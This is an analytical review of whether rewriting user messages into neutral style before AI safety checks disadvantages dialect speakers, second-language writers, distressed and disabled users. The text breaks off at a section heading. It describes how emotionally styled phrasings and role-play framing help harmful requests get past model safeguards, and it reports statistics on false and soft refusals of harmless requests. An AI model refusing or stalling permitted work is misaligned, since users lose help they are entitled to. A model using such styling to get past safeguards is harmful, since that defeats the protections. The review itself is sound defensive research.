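# Does rewriting user messages into neutral style for safety penalize dialect speakers, second-language writers, people in distress and disabled users?

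## What does it mean to neutralize a user's style before a safety check?

Style neutralization is a preprocessing step for AI chat systems. Before a safety check examines the user's message, or before the chat model answers it, a program called a rewriter puts the message into plain, unemotional standard wording that should keep its meaning. The rewriter can be a second language model or a set of fixed rules. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) proposed the step as a defense against people who phrase harmful requests in a fearful or curious tone to get past a model's safeguards.

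A system cannot know in advance which users mean harm, so it would have to rewrite everyone's messages. Many people do not write neutral standard English. Some speak a dialect such as African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Others write in a second language, in distress, or with a disability that affects how they produce text. Whether rewriting leaves these users worse off depends first on how the system decides what to answer.

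### How a chat system decides whether to answer

One common safeguard is a moderation classifier, a separate model that scores text as harmful or harmless. A classifier that screens a chat model's traffic is also called a guard model. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, the classifier computes a risk score S(x) for a text x, and the system lets the text through if S(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a preset threshold. The paper gives this rule for a model's replies, but it works the same way for users' messages. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. The share of harmless messages that a check flags is its false positive rate. Harmless messages that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as medical or legal questions, are the most likely to be flagged.

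Some developers deliberately accept a high false positive rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are likely benign, so that "a request has to look very clearly safe" to get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Because the request has to look safe, a harmless one can be flagged for the way it is worded.

According to Anthropic's support pages, classifiers run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and a less capable model may answer the requests they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. Most of the earlier biology fallbacks, then, were for requests that Anthropic was willing to let its best model answer.

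The chat model itself can also refuse, because its developer trained it to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained older models to comply if the user's intent seemed acceptable and to refuse otherwise. Since GPT-5, the company has trained models to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, each reply gets a reward of h × s, where h scores its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1, so a reply gets little reward if it is safe but useless and none if it is unsafe.

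A model that misjudges a harmless user may leave the task undone without openly declining, for instance by offering generalities or asking for information it does not need. A researcher who counts only open refusals will miss these soft refusals.

Large systems combine classifiers with trained refusal, and what they refuse can depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that the model refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor did. It also says the model was trained to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Below, "safety check" means any step that decides whether the system may answer a message, either in a separate classifier or in the chat model itself.

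### Why wording matters when the meaning stays the same

A safety check must infer a user's intent from words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much a single word can affect refusals. They took harmless prompts that eight open models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym free of harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as irrelevant changed refusals by 2 points at most, so the drop was not caused by editing alone.

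In one of the eight models, words that name a register (a level or tone of language), such as "poetic" or "sassy", had their own effect. Adding one to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse cut refusals by 30 points, though it also changed the kind of reply the prompt asked for. The models are fairly small, and most of the prompts came from a set that already provokes false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). Refusal rates for ordinary messages would probably change less.

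Training partly explains this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on stock refusal sentences with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. Models trained on the stock sentences learned to associate refusal with isolated risky words. Even training on a repeated opening with no safety language led to more false refusals than training on the reasons alone. Yuan and colleagues give a single example from a production model, in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered one phrasing of a technical question and flatly refused another that asked for the same information.

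Guard models show a similar weakness. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies and checked whether six open guard models kept their verdicts. Among replies that a guard had confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that flipped the label. With paraphrases in legalese, pirate talk and other theatrical styles, the figure rose to about 6% for the larger version of Llama Guard and 19% for the larger version of Granite Guardian. Theatrical styles differ from real dialects, and these were replies rather than user messages, but the increase suggests that distance from ordinary prose matters more than rewording itself. *Style Over Substance* (2026), also on replies, found that adding one decorative sentence changed 8 to 20% of the verdicts of certain safety judges.

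Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) present contrary evidence in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, rewording the user's English instructions in six ways, including typos, casual phrasing and wordy politeness. No general-purpose guard changed its verdicts more than 1.4 points beyond what a meaningless change of spacing produced. Register did affect some false positive rates, but not in a consistent direction. Wordy politeness lowered one small guard's rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

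However, these guards had access to the record of the agent's actions, and the strongest returned the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request. A check on a chat message often has little information besides the message itself. The finding is a good reason not to assume that every check is sensitive to style, but it does not show that chat checks are insensitive to it.

### Where the rewriter sits

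Suppose a tired user types this harmless message: "pls this shift killin me fr, i cant do another one. how i tell my boss i need tmrw off". A rewriter might turn it into "How do I tell my manager that I need tomorrow off?" What happens next depends on where the designers put the rewriter.

In placement (a), only the safety check receives the rewrite. This requires a classifier separate from the chat model. The classifier scores the neutral question about a day off, and if the score is low enough, the chat model answers the original message, including the plea and the exhaustion. Because the chat model is itself trained to refuse some requests and still reads the original wording, "killin" could still trigger a false refusal.

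In placement (b), which Panda and Rai proposed, the safety check and the chat model both receive only the neutral rewrite, so neither can recover what the rewriter dropped.

In placement (c), the system checks both versions, and the chat model normally answers the original. The designers then need a rule for when the two results disagree. Say a classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless originals and 3% of their rewrites. If one flag is enough to block a message, the false positive rate is between 4% and 7%, depending on how much the errors overlap. If the system blocks a message only when the classifier flags both versions, the rate is at most 3%, but more harmful messages get through.

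*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) presents a system of this kind, although its rewriter removes role-play and other framing more than tone. The system produces five rewrites, and four language models score the risk of each version, including the original, from 0 to 10. If any version averages 6 or more, the system blocks the message, so one bad rewrite can block a harmless message. If every version averages below 3, the chat model receives the original unchanged. In all other cases, the system attaches a warning to the version it sends. If the rewrites look riskier on average than the original, it sends the riskiest rewrite, which amounts to placement (b) for the messages that are hardest to judge. Otherwise it sends the original.

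### Why people depart from neutral wording

The invented message leaves out a word: "this shift killin me" has no "is". Several quite different writers could have produced that gap.

A dialect belongs to a community and has its own regular grammar and vocabulary. The grammar of African American English (AAE), for example, allows a speaker to drop "is" where standard English would allow the contraction "'s", so the sentence is complete without it. A rewriter that "corrects" a dialect as if it were faulty standard English is in effect translating it.

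A second-language writer may also leave out "is" because their first language does without it, as Russian does in the present tense. These writers are usually trying to write standard English, so they may welcome a correction if it matches what they meant.

Register varies with the situation rather than the person. A user who chooses to write "pls" and "fr" (for real) might write a formal letter to a bank an hour later. Distress shows up largely in register, as pleading, repetition or loss of composure. A rewriter that aims for unemotional wording removes these signs of the writer's state by design.

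Disability can shape writing by making each word slow to produce. *Telling tales*, an article on communication aids for people who have difficulty speaking, gives typical output as 2 words a minute for users who scan through options and 8 to 10 for those who select directly, compared with 125 to 185 in speech. The 20-word message above takes two minutes at 10 words a minute and ten minutes at 2. Anyone writing at that speed has good reason to leave out whatever the reader can fill in. Aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, can make it hard to write at all and to understand written language.

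One person may fit several of these descriptions. All these groups write differently from "neutral" English, which is itself a variety, the one that schools and official documents use. A rewriter has far more to change in their messages than in those of people who already write that variety, so it has more chances to make mistakes.

### Four ways a user can lose

The sections that follow test four possible penalties, all of which the tired worker could suffer.

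The most visible error is a false refusal. A rewriter might turn the opening into "My work is killing me and I cannot go on", and a self-harm classifier might then block a question about a day off. Rewriting can also help the user here, since the neutral version given earlier removes the word most likely to trigger a check.

A rewrite that changes the meaning of a message can lead to a worse answer. If the rewrite reads "How do I tell my manager that I am off tomorrow?", the chat model will draft a message announcing leave that the manager never granted. The user gets a fluent reply to a question they did not ask and may not realize why it does not fit.

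Lost context is harder to notice because the rewrite can be accurate but incomplete. The neutral version keeps the user's question about a day off but drops the exhaustion, which made sick leave or the number of shifts worth mentioning in the reply.

Missed protection happens when the rewriter removes a warning sign. "I cant do another one" probably means ordinary tiredness, but in a longer and darker message a similar phrase could be the only signal of danger. OpenAI (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of conversations, "such as those showing signs of acute distress", to models better suited to them. A router that received only neutral text would have far fewer of these signs to detect.

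A count of refusals would include only the first of these penalties. Where the rewriter is placed largely determines which of the others can occur.

| Penalty | (a) Only the check gets the rewrite | (b) The rewrite replaces the original | (c) The system checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal | Possible, from the check or from the model's own refusal | Possible, if the rewrite looks riskier | Possible, and likelier if one flag is enough |
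| Changed meaning | No, the model answers the original | Yes | Only if the system forwards a rewrite |
| Lost context | Only for the check | For the check and the model | Only if the system forwards a rewrite |
| Missed protection | Possible, if the check is what detects distress | Yes | Unlikely, since the original also gets a check |

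## What was shown about style neutralization, and what was not tested?

Panda and Rai tested style neutralization only on harmful messages. Their experiment is good evidence that rewriting makes some attacks fail, but it doesn't show how rewriting affects people who send harmless messages, who bear all four penalties. Later work on related defenses provides some of that evidence.

### How the defense performed

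Panda and Rai sampled 156 harmful requests from the benchmark MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench. They found that chat models often refused the plain version of a harmful request but answered it when it was written in an emotional or social tone. As a defense, they had OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 rewrite each styled request in a neutral tone before sending it to 16 chat models. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the replies were harmful, and these judgments were used to calculate the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully).

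Rewriting lowered this rate for every model on every benchmark. On HarmBench, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 63.0% to 14.0% and GPT-4o mini from 28.0% to 11.5%. Averaged over the 16 models, the published rates come to:

| Benchmark | Original request | Styled request | Styled request after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

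Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted successes. GPT-4.1 wrote eleven styled versions of each request, one per tone, but every HarmBench rate corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 200, not versions out of 2,200, so a request apparently counted as answered if any of its eleven versions worked. The rates for single tones support this reading, since none exceeded 13.8% on HarmBench across all models. Eleven attempts are more likely than one to produce at least one success, whatever the tone. The rates after rewriting also fit one result per request, but Panda and Rai do not say whether that result is based on eleven rewrites or one. If it was one, the table exaggerates the benefit of the defense.

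The rewriting was also easy, because GPT-4.1 was removing tones that it had itself added to plain requests. A message from someone who is actually frightened has no plain original to recover.

### Did the rewriter remove only tone?

Panda and Rai describe the drop as "causal evidence" that style, rather than incidental rewording, accounts for much of the attacks' success. The JailbreakHub results make this doubtful. If the rewriter had removed only the added tone, the success rate should have returned to roughly the level of the original requests, as it did on HarmBench. On JailbreakHub it fell far below that level, with Llama-3.1-8B giving harmful answers to 49.4% of the originals and 7.0% of the requests after rewriting.

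The counting rule cannot explain this gap, because each original had one chance to succeed and each rewritten request had at least one. Grok 4 is the clearest case. Adding tone raised its success rate on JailbreakHub only from 9.0% to 9.6%, so there was almost no tone effect to remove, yet rewriting cut the rate to 1.9%.

The most likely explanation is the kind of prompt in JailbreakHub. It collects prompts that people have used against chatbots, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DoubtProbe* that such prompts often put a harmful request inside role-play. A rewriter told to keep its phrasing short would probably drop the role-play. GPT-4.1 may also have softened some requests or declined to rewrite them. Panda and Rai had two people check a sample of GPT-4.1's verdicts on replies, but they report no such check on whether its rewrites kept the meaning.

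An honest user's background looks much like an attacker's cover story. If a nurse mentions her ward before asking about overdoses, a rewriter that routinely removes framing would remove that detail too.

The rewriter's instructions include one example rewrite. It removes the user's expression of worry, as intended, but also changes the meaning slightly by adding an explanation the user never gave.

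Other evidence suggests that language models change more than tone whenever they rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives with rewrites by three models on 13 markers of style. The markers shifted by an average of 1.16 standard deviations when the models were told simply to rewrite, and by 0.76 when they were told to preserve the author's voice. The instruction to preserve voice had little effect on changes to first-person pronouns and function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the"). The shifts may differ in size for chat messages, which are mostly shorter than personal narratives, but a designer cannot count on an instruction alone to limit a rewriter to tone.

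### The tones on the list

The rewriter's instructions name eleven tones to turn into neutral wording:

- angry or hostile
- curious or inquisitive
- desperate or pleading
- fearful or anxious
- flattering or complimentary
- kind or compassionate
- passive-aggressive
- polite or formal
- sad or mournful
- scolding or reproachful
- threatening or intimidating

The list includes fearful, desperate and sad styles, which are also how people in trouble write. It also includes polite wording, which many people use with everyone. The instructions do not mention dialect or second-language English, so the rewriter has no guidance on whether to keep them.

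Removing some tones gives much more protection than removing others. On HarmBench, 9.7% of fearful versions drew a harmful answer where the original request had not, compared with 6.3% of sad versions and only 1.6% of desperate ones. On these numbers, a designer could leave desperate wording in place with little loss of security. Exempting fearful wording is harder to justify, because fear was the most effective tone by this measure and is also common among people who need help.

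### What the experiment could not show

Panda and Rai used only harmful inputs, so they could not measure false refusals or the quality of answers to legitimate questions. They also did not test dialect. The attack success rate does not measure these problems. It would be 0%, the best possible score, even if the rewriter replaced every message with a question about the weather.

They acknowledge that they tested only single messages and did not consider attackers who adapt to the rewriter. They also did not compare rewriting with training the chat model on varied styles, which would leave users' messages unchanged.

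Other studies also report only how a defense affects attacks. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that cleans and lightly paraphrases prompts. It cut attack success from about 36% to 28% on a safety-trained model. Their test pool included harmless prompts, but they report only attack success rates for this defense.

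### What rewriting costs on ordinary prompts

Rewriting prompts as a defense is older than style neutralization, and an early test included harmless prompts. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that append machine-generated gibberish to a harmful request. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. Attack success on the model Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without the gibberish.

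They then paraphrased ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Answer quality fell by about 10%, and by 15% for the model Guanaco. One cause was that ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received that answer as the user's message and thanked the user for the information. ChatGPT also sometimes refused to paraphrase harmful requests. A rewriter can therefore act as an extra safety check, but it might also wrongly refuse harmless messages.

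Because of this drawback, Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags as suspicious. The detector they tested measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Grammar mistakes raise perplexity, and the detector flagged up to about one in ten ordinary prompts. Selective rewriting would spare most users, but with this detector the drawback might fall mainly on people who write nonstandard English, whose sentences may have high perplexity for reasons unrelated to any attack.

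More recently, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, tested Semantic Smooth, a defense that transforms prompts in ways meant to keep their meaning, on 200 AlpacaEval prompts. A language model judged whether each reply was better than one from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model.

| Model | Replies preferred, no defense | Replies preferred, Semantic Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 97.6% | 87.1% |
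| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.6% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.8% | 46.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72.2% | 34.1% |

The stronger models lost 4 to 11 points and the small ones 27 to 38, perhaps because a strong model handles a clumsy rewrite better. The stronger models' losses could be larger than they look, because text-davinci-003 is a weak opponent and a reply can get noticeably worse and still beat it. On the other hand, Li and colleagues included Semantic Smooth to compare with their own method and may not have tuned it fully.

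These defenses paraphrase or transform the whole prompt, whereas a style neutralizer should change only the tone. A good neutralizer might therefore reduce response quality less on prompts that are already plain, but we can infer little from AlpacaEval scores about how much quality would drop for messages far from neutral English.

### Does rewriting cause false refusals or prevent them?

On average, rewriting may prevent some refusals of harmless prompts. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven defenses on six open models. Their harmless prompts were 1,000 real user messages from the Open Assistant dataset and 200 XSTest questions that contain alarming words. They counted both partial and complete refusals. With Self-Paraphrase, a defense that rewords the prompt before the model answers, the models often avoided refusing the harmless prompts. By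 contrast, a perplexity filter like the one Jain and colleagues tested led to very high rates of complete refusal on the Open Assistant messages.

Self-Paraphrase also let more harmful requests through. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 7.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts with no defense and 31.5% with Self-Paraphrase, and acceptance rose on five of the six models. Rewording seems to make requests look milder whether or not they are harmful. If so, it works much like raising a classifier's threshold for refusal, which reduces both false refusals and protection.

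This is compatible with the success that Panda and Rai report, because their styled requests contained styling that the rewriter could remove, while the XSTest prompts were already plain. Some of their own figures show the same softening. On HarmBench, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the original requests and to 21.0% after styling and rewriting, although the rewritten requests may have had more chances to succeed.

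*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to associate refusal with risky words and also with harmless phrases that appear alongside harmful requests in training, including requests for help. Refusals fell when the researchers rephrased harmless queries to be less similar to these phrases. A neutralizer that removes a plea for help could have the same effect, but the researchers did not test one.

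Rewriting could reduce false refusals on average and still disadvantage some groups. If a rewriter handles standard English well but misreads a dialect, speakers of that dialect might see a smaller reduction, or new false refusals.

### Neutralizing harmless emotional messages

The closest test of neutralization on harmless text measured accuracy rather than refusals. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote each of 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotions, including fear and sadness, while keeping the numbers and relationships. Across 18 models, emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Neutralizing the emotional versions recovered most of the lost accuracy.

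Dokme and colleagues also tested paraphrases without emotion, a control that Panda and Rai lacked. These paraphrases caused no such loss, so rewording alone does not explain the drop. This is the best evidence that a distressed user can benefit when the chat model receives a neutral rewrite, as in placement (b).

The benefit may not extend far beyond problems of this kind, whose answers don't depend on how the person asking feels. Good advice about a debt or an illness often does depend on that. The same kind of model also added and removed the emotion, so the neutralizer was again working on emotion that had been artificially added to a plain problem.

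### Keeping the rewrite away from the chat model

The defense in *DoubtProbe* avoids many of these problems because the chat model always receives the original message. One part of the defense extracts a structured summary of the request, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. It treats lost information as a sign that the user may be hiding something. A second part examines the original message.

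Yin and colleagues report false positive rates of 2.2% on AlpacaEval and 1.6% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. These results suggest that a system can use a rewrite for its safety check without flagging many ordinary prompts.

Its central assumption could work against dialect speakers, however. If the model that writes the summary misunderstands a dialect, the rebuilt request will differ from the original, and the system may treat that difference as evidence of an attack. A low false positive rate on AlpacaEval does not settle whether this happens. A direct test would need the same harmless request in both standard English and a dialect, and none of the test sets described here includes such pairs.

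### Do deployed systems rewrite messages?

There is little evidence on whether deployed systems rewrite user messages. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems as combining an input filter and a guard model. Some add a probe that reads the chat model's internal activity, or an intervention while the model generates its reply. The paper does not mention a rewriter, but its description is brief and is not a survey of companies, so it does not rule out rewriting in some systems. In placement (b), users would see only the reply and might never know their message had been rewritten.

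Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments also suggest that a company should test a rewriter together with its other safeguards before adding it. They measured seven safeguards separately and estimated that the combined system would have a false refusal rate of 60%, but it refused 83% of the harmless test prompts. A rewriter that looks acceptable by itself could likewise cause more false refusals when combined with other safeguards, particularly if it changes the text that later checks receive.

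## What does a rewriter change in dialect and in other varieties of English?

Style neutralization requires standard wording, so a rewriter has to translate any dialect it receives. Mistakes in that translation are hard to notice because the result is fluent standard English. A rewriter could in principle remove the emotion from a message without changing the writer's grammar.

### How a small correction changes a request

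African American English verbs mark some differences that standard English expresses with adverbs or not at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes one example, habitual "be", as an uninflected "be" that marks a repeated action. "He be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. "He working", with "is" dropped, normally means that he is working now. A rewriter that corrects both to "he is working" erases the difference.

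Suppose a user writes: "my daddy be dizzy from his pressure pills. he dizzy now. should he skip tonight". The dizziness keeps coming back, and it has just come back again. A rewriter might change the request in three steps:

1. It replaces "be dizzy" with "is dizzy", which drops the information that this happens regularly.
2. It correctly expands "he dizzy now" to "he is dizzy now".
3. The two sentences now seem to repeat each other, so it merges them into "My father is dizzy from his blood pressure medication. Should he skip tonight's dose?"

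The rewrite is about a single episode. Adding the word "often" would have made it accurate. In placement (b), where the chat model receives only the rewrite, the model might treat the dizziness as a new reaction. It could then leave out the most useful advice, which is to have a doctor review a drug that repeatedly makes him dizzy.

Pragmatic markers, which signal politeness, attitude or relationship more than content, are easier to lose because the sentence seems complete without them. In Singaporean English, "lah" changes how forceful a statement sounds. If a user wants help telling a close friend "cannot make it lah" and the rewriter changes this to "I am unable to attend", the chat model may draft a stiff apology.

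### Do models misread dialect in practice?

In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) tested translation between African American English (AAE) and standard English in both directions. They collected 346 AAE texts from sources such as social media, interviews and song lyrics, and four AAE speakers wrote a standard English version of each. Four language models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, then translated the texts, and AAE speakers rated a sample of the results.

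When the models rewrote AAE in standard English, they preserved meaning and tone less well than when they rewrote standard English in AAE, although the standard English mostly sounded more natural. This may be partly because the models removed swear words. But the gap also appeared in texts without offensive words, so Deas and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble interpreting AAE itself.

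The models usually interpreted habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives correctly, so the error in the dizziness example is possible but probably not typical. They had more trouble with slang and with words that look like standard English but work differently, such as "been", which in AAE can place an event or state far in the past.

| AAE text | AAE speaker's version | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
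| "been wilding since a juvi" | "I was wild since I was a juvenile" | "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention" (ChatGPT) |
| "It used to be broken controllers" | "There used to be broken controllers" | "It used to be that controllers would break" (GPT-4) |
| "he faded" | "he's high" | "he faded" (Flan-T5) |

The first error could directly affect a safety check, because ChatGPT added a history of detention that is not in the AAE speaker's version. The third could have the opposite effect, since a check that cannot interpret the slang would miss the reference to drugs. In another text, GPT-4 misread a word the speaker used for himself as a reference to someone else.

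These models are old, but the GPT models had an advantage over a safety rewriter because their instructions identified the text as AAE. A safety rewriter would have to detect the dialect itself.

Newer models can often recognize AAE features. De Timmerman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini whether 100 interview excerpts contained each of five features. With instructions drafted by another AI model and finalized by the researchers, neither model missed an excerpt that contained habitual "be". However, on average, only about half of the positive answers were correct for GPT-4.1 mini and for Gemini with reasoning off. With reasoning on and better instructions, Gemini's share of correct positive answers rose to 85%. The models were less accurate at locating a dropped "is", which leaves no word to point to. Recognizing a feature when asked about it is also easier than translating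 it unprompted, so these results show only that a competent rewriter is feasible.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English, and three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the translations. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived, but that figure would include any cases where they agreed that it had changed. Most translations were probably faithful, because one answer dominated several of the questions, but the paper does not report the share.

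A separate classifier labelled the sentiment of each tweet and its translation, and the two labels differed in 19% of cases. Of the 8,473 tweets labelled negative, 14% had a translation labelled neutral or positive. Either the translation softened the tweet or the classifier mislabelled the original AAE. In both cases, a check for hostility or distress could give a different result after rewriting.

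### The pull toward standard English

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues tested a more general tendency. They gave six open models the first part of an AAE tweet and compared two ways to finish it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Across the dataset, the standard ending was more predictable than the AAE one for every model, even after an AAE opening. Standard spellings are more common in training data and so easier to predict, which means this result alone does not show that a model would rewrite a user's words. The researchers also had the models choose between the endings, and four of the six chose the standard one more often. That result depended on where they cut the tweets. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending in 60.1% of cases instead of 40.1%. The researchers attribute the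 change to awkward joins that made the mismatched ending ungrammatical. A measure based on the models' probabilities favored standard English wherever they cut the tweets.

De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar tendency in conversation. When models wrote the next turn of an interview with an AAE speaker, 5.0 to 7.5% of their turns contained at least one of the five AAE features, compared with 14% of the real turns. Gemini with reasoning detected the features best and used them least. The 14% figure comes from only 100 turns, but the contrast suggests that a model may detect a dialect and still replace it.

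A neutralizer is meant to produce standard wording. The model's tendency toward such wording becomes a problem if designers want to remove only emotion and keep the dialect, because instructions to keep it would work against that tendency.

Wu and colleagues reduced the tendency with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and requires no retraining. They ran matched AAE and standard texts through each model and averaged the difference between the two internal states at each layer *l*. Scaled to length 1, this average gives a "dialect direction" v_l. To find the layers that matter most, they added noise to the AAE words, restored the clean activity one layer at a time, and kept the four layers where this best brought back the preference for AAE. While the model runs, the method changes the internal state h_l in those layers:

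h_l′ = h_l + β · w_l · v_l

The weight w_l is larger for layers with more influence, and β sets the overall strength.

Steering made the models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the AAE ending after an AAE opening. A prompt with worked examples raised the rate by only 5 to 10 points. When AAE speakers compared generated endings, they judged the steered version closer to the dialect 73% of the time and the original version closer 10% of the time. The researchers did not test steering on rewriting. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model do not have.

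### What disappears from other varieties of English

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) counts what rewriting removes from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The study used 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and, for comparison, 539 in American English. Five open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text under three instructions, which produced 22,350 rewrites.

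The researchers then searched the texts for 108 markers of the three non-American varieties. Some were lexical, such as "prepone" (to move something earlier), and others were syntactic, such as "discuss about". The pragmatic ones included "kindly", which signals respect for rank in Indian English. For each text, they calculated an identity erasure rate:

IER = (M_original − M_output) / M_original

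Here M is the number of markers in the text. "Kindly do the needful & revert back" contains three, so a rewrite that keeps only "revert back" has an IER of 2/3.

When the instruction was to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed more than half of all markers:

| Marker type | Share erased | Erased | Chances to erase (markers × five models) |
|---|---|---|---|
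| Pragmatic | 71.5% | 708 | 990 |
| Syntactic | 56.3% | 467 | 830 |
| Lexical | 37.1% | 482 | 1,300 |
| All | 53.1% | 1,657 | 3,120 |

The paper's headline figure is much lower, an average erasure rate of 10.26%. It covers all three instructions, two of which caused less erasure than the "professional" one, but that instruction alone still averages only 11.56%. The main reason for the gap seems to be that the headline figure averages over texts instead of markers. Most texts contain no markers, since there are only 624 markers in 1,490 texts. The paper says it excludes texts without markers, yet its averages are based on all 1,490 texts per model, so those texts apparently count as zero. If the markers were concentrated in about 320 texts, an average of 11.56% over all texts would be consistent with the loss of 53.1% of markers. The 53.1% figure better describes what happens to a person who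 uses these expressions.

The instructions behind both figures asked for professional or clearer text, so neither figure measures what a safety rewriter would do. A neutralizer that changed only emotional wording could erase fewer markers. But Panda and Rai told their rewriter to remove tones including "polite or formal", so it might delete "kindly" and "respected sir" as instructed.

Erasing a marker also does not always lose meaning. Changing "discuss about" to "discuss" leaves the request intact. "Revert back" means "reply" in Indian English, and changing it to "respond" could keep a chat model from treating it as a request to undo something. The erasure rate counts these changes the same as the loss of a marker of the writer's stance toward the reader. Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of the three varieties which losses mattered.

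### Why a high similarity score proves little

To check whether meaning survived, Navneet and colleagues used a semantic preservation score. A language model turns the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers called embeddings, e_orig and e_out, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

SPS = (e_orig · e_out) / (‖e_orig‖ ‖e_out‖)

A score near 1 means the embeddings point in almost the same direction. The rewrites averaged 0.748, and the researchers conclude that models preserve meaning while erasing markers.

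However, embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. "He be working" and "he is working" concern the same person and activity, so they would probably get a high similarity score even though the first describes a habit and the second the present moment. A user's request can depend on that difference. *Voice Under Revision* reports an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between personal narratives and their rewrites, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. A score far above 0.22 shows that the rewrite still tells roughly the same story, but not that every detail survived.

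The similarity score can also be low when the markers survive. Under the "professional" instruction, Qwen3-8B had the lowest similarity of the five models (0.589) and the lowest erasure rate (3.5%), perhaps because it added its own text around the user's words, which would preserve markers and reduce similarity. Mistral-7B had the highest similarity (0.857) and the highest erasure rate (20.5%), so a designer who chose a rewriter by similarity alone would have picked the model that erased the most.

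### Does it help to ask the rewriter to preserve the writer's voice?

The simplest remedy is an instruction, and its measured effect is modest. Navneet and colleagues compared three:

| Instruction | Average erasure rate |
|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatically correct | 11.56% |
| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.34% |
| Improve clarity and grammar while preserving cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.21% |

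They report that the preservation instruction reduced erasure by 29%, but most of that reduction came from dropping the request for professional text. Compared with a similar request for clarity that lacked the words about cultural voice, the instruction reduced erasure by only 12%. In Mistral-7B's rewrites, cases where a marker like "kindly" survived but no longer conveyed respect for rank also rose from 8% to 23%. A stricter method, which tagged the markers and constrained the model to copy them, reduced erasure by 47% in a test on 200 texts.

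In *Voice Under Revision*, a similar instruction also only partly worked on much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It limited what the models added more than what they removed. Changes in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but those in first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. In one case, Claude responded to the instruction by adding literary flourishes.

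The study did not test dialect, but its results suggest a risk for AAE. Function words such as "be", "been" and "ain't" carry much of AAE's grammar, and the instruction protected words of this kind least. Speechlike text also tended to change more. When asked to improve the narratives, the models removed the most contractions from transcripts of spoken interviews, fewer from Reddit posts and very few from written recollections.

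The rewrites also used fewer words like "because" and "therefore", even when the rewriter was asked to keep the author's voice. If a rewrite drops these words, a safety check could miss that a user's harmless reason explains the request.

### When translating a dialect helps

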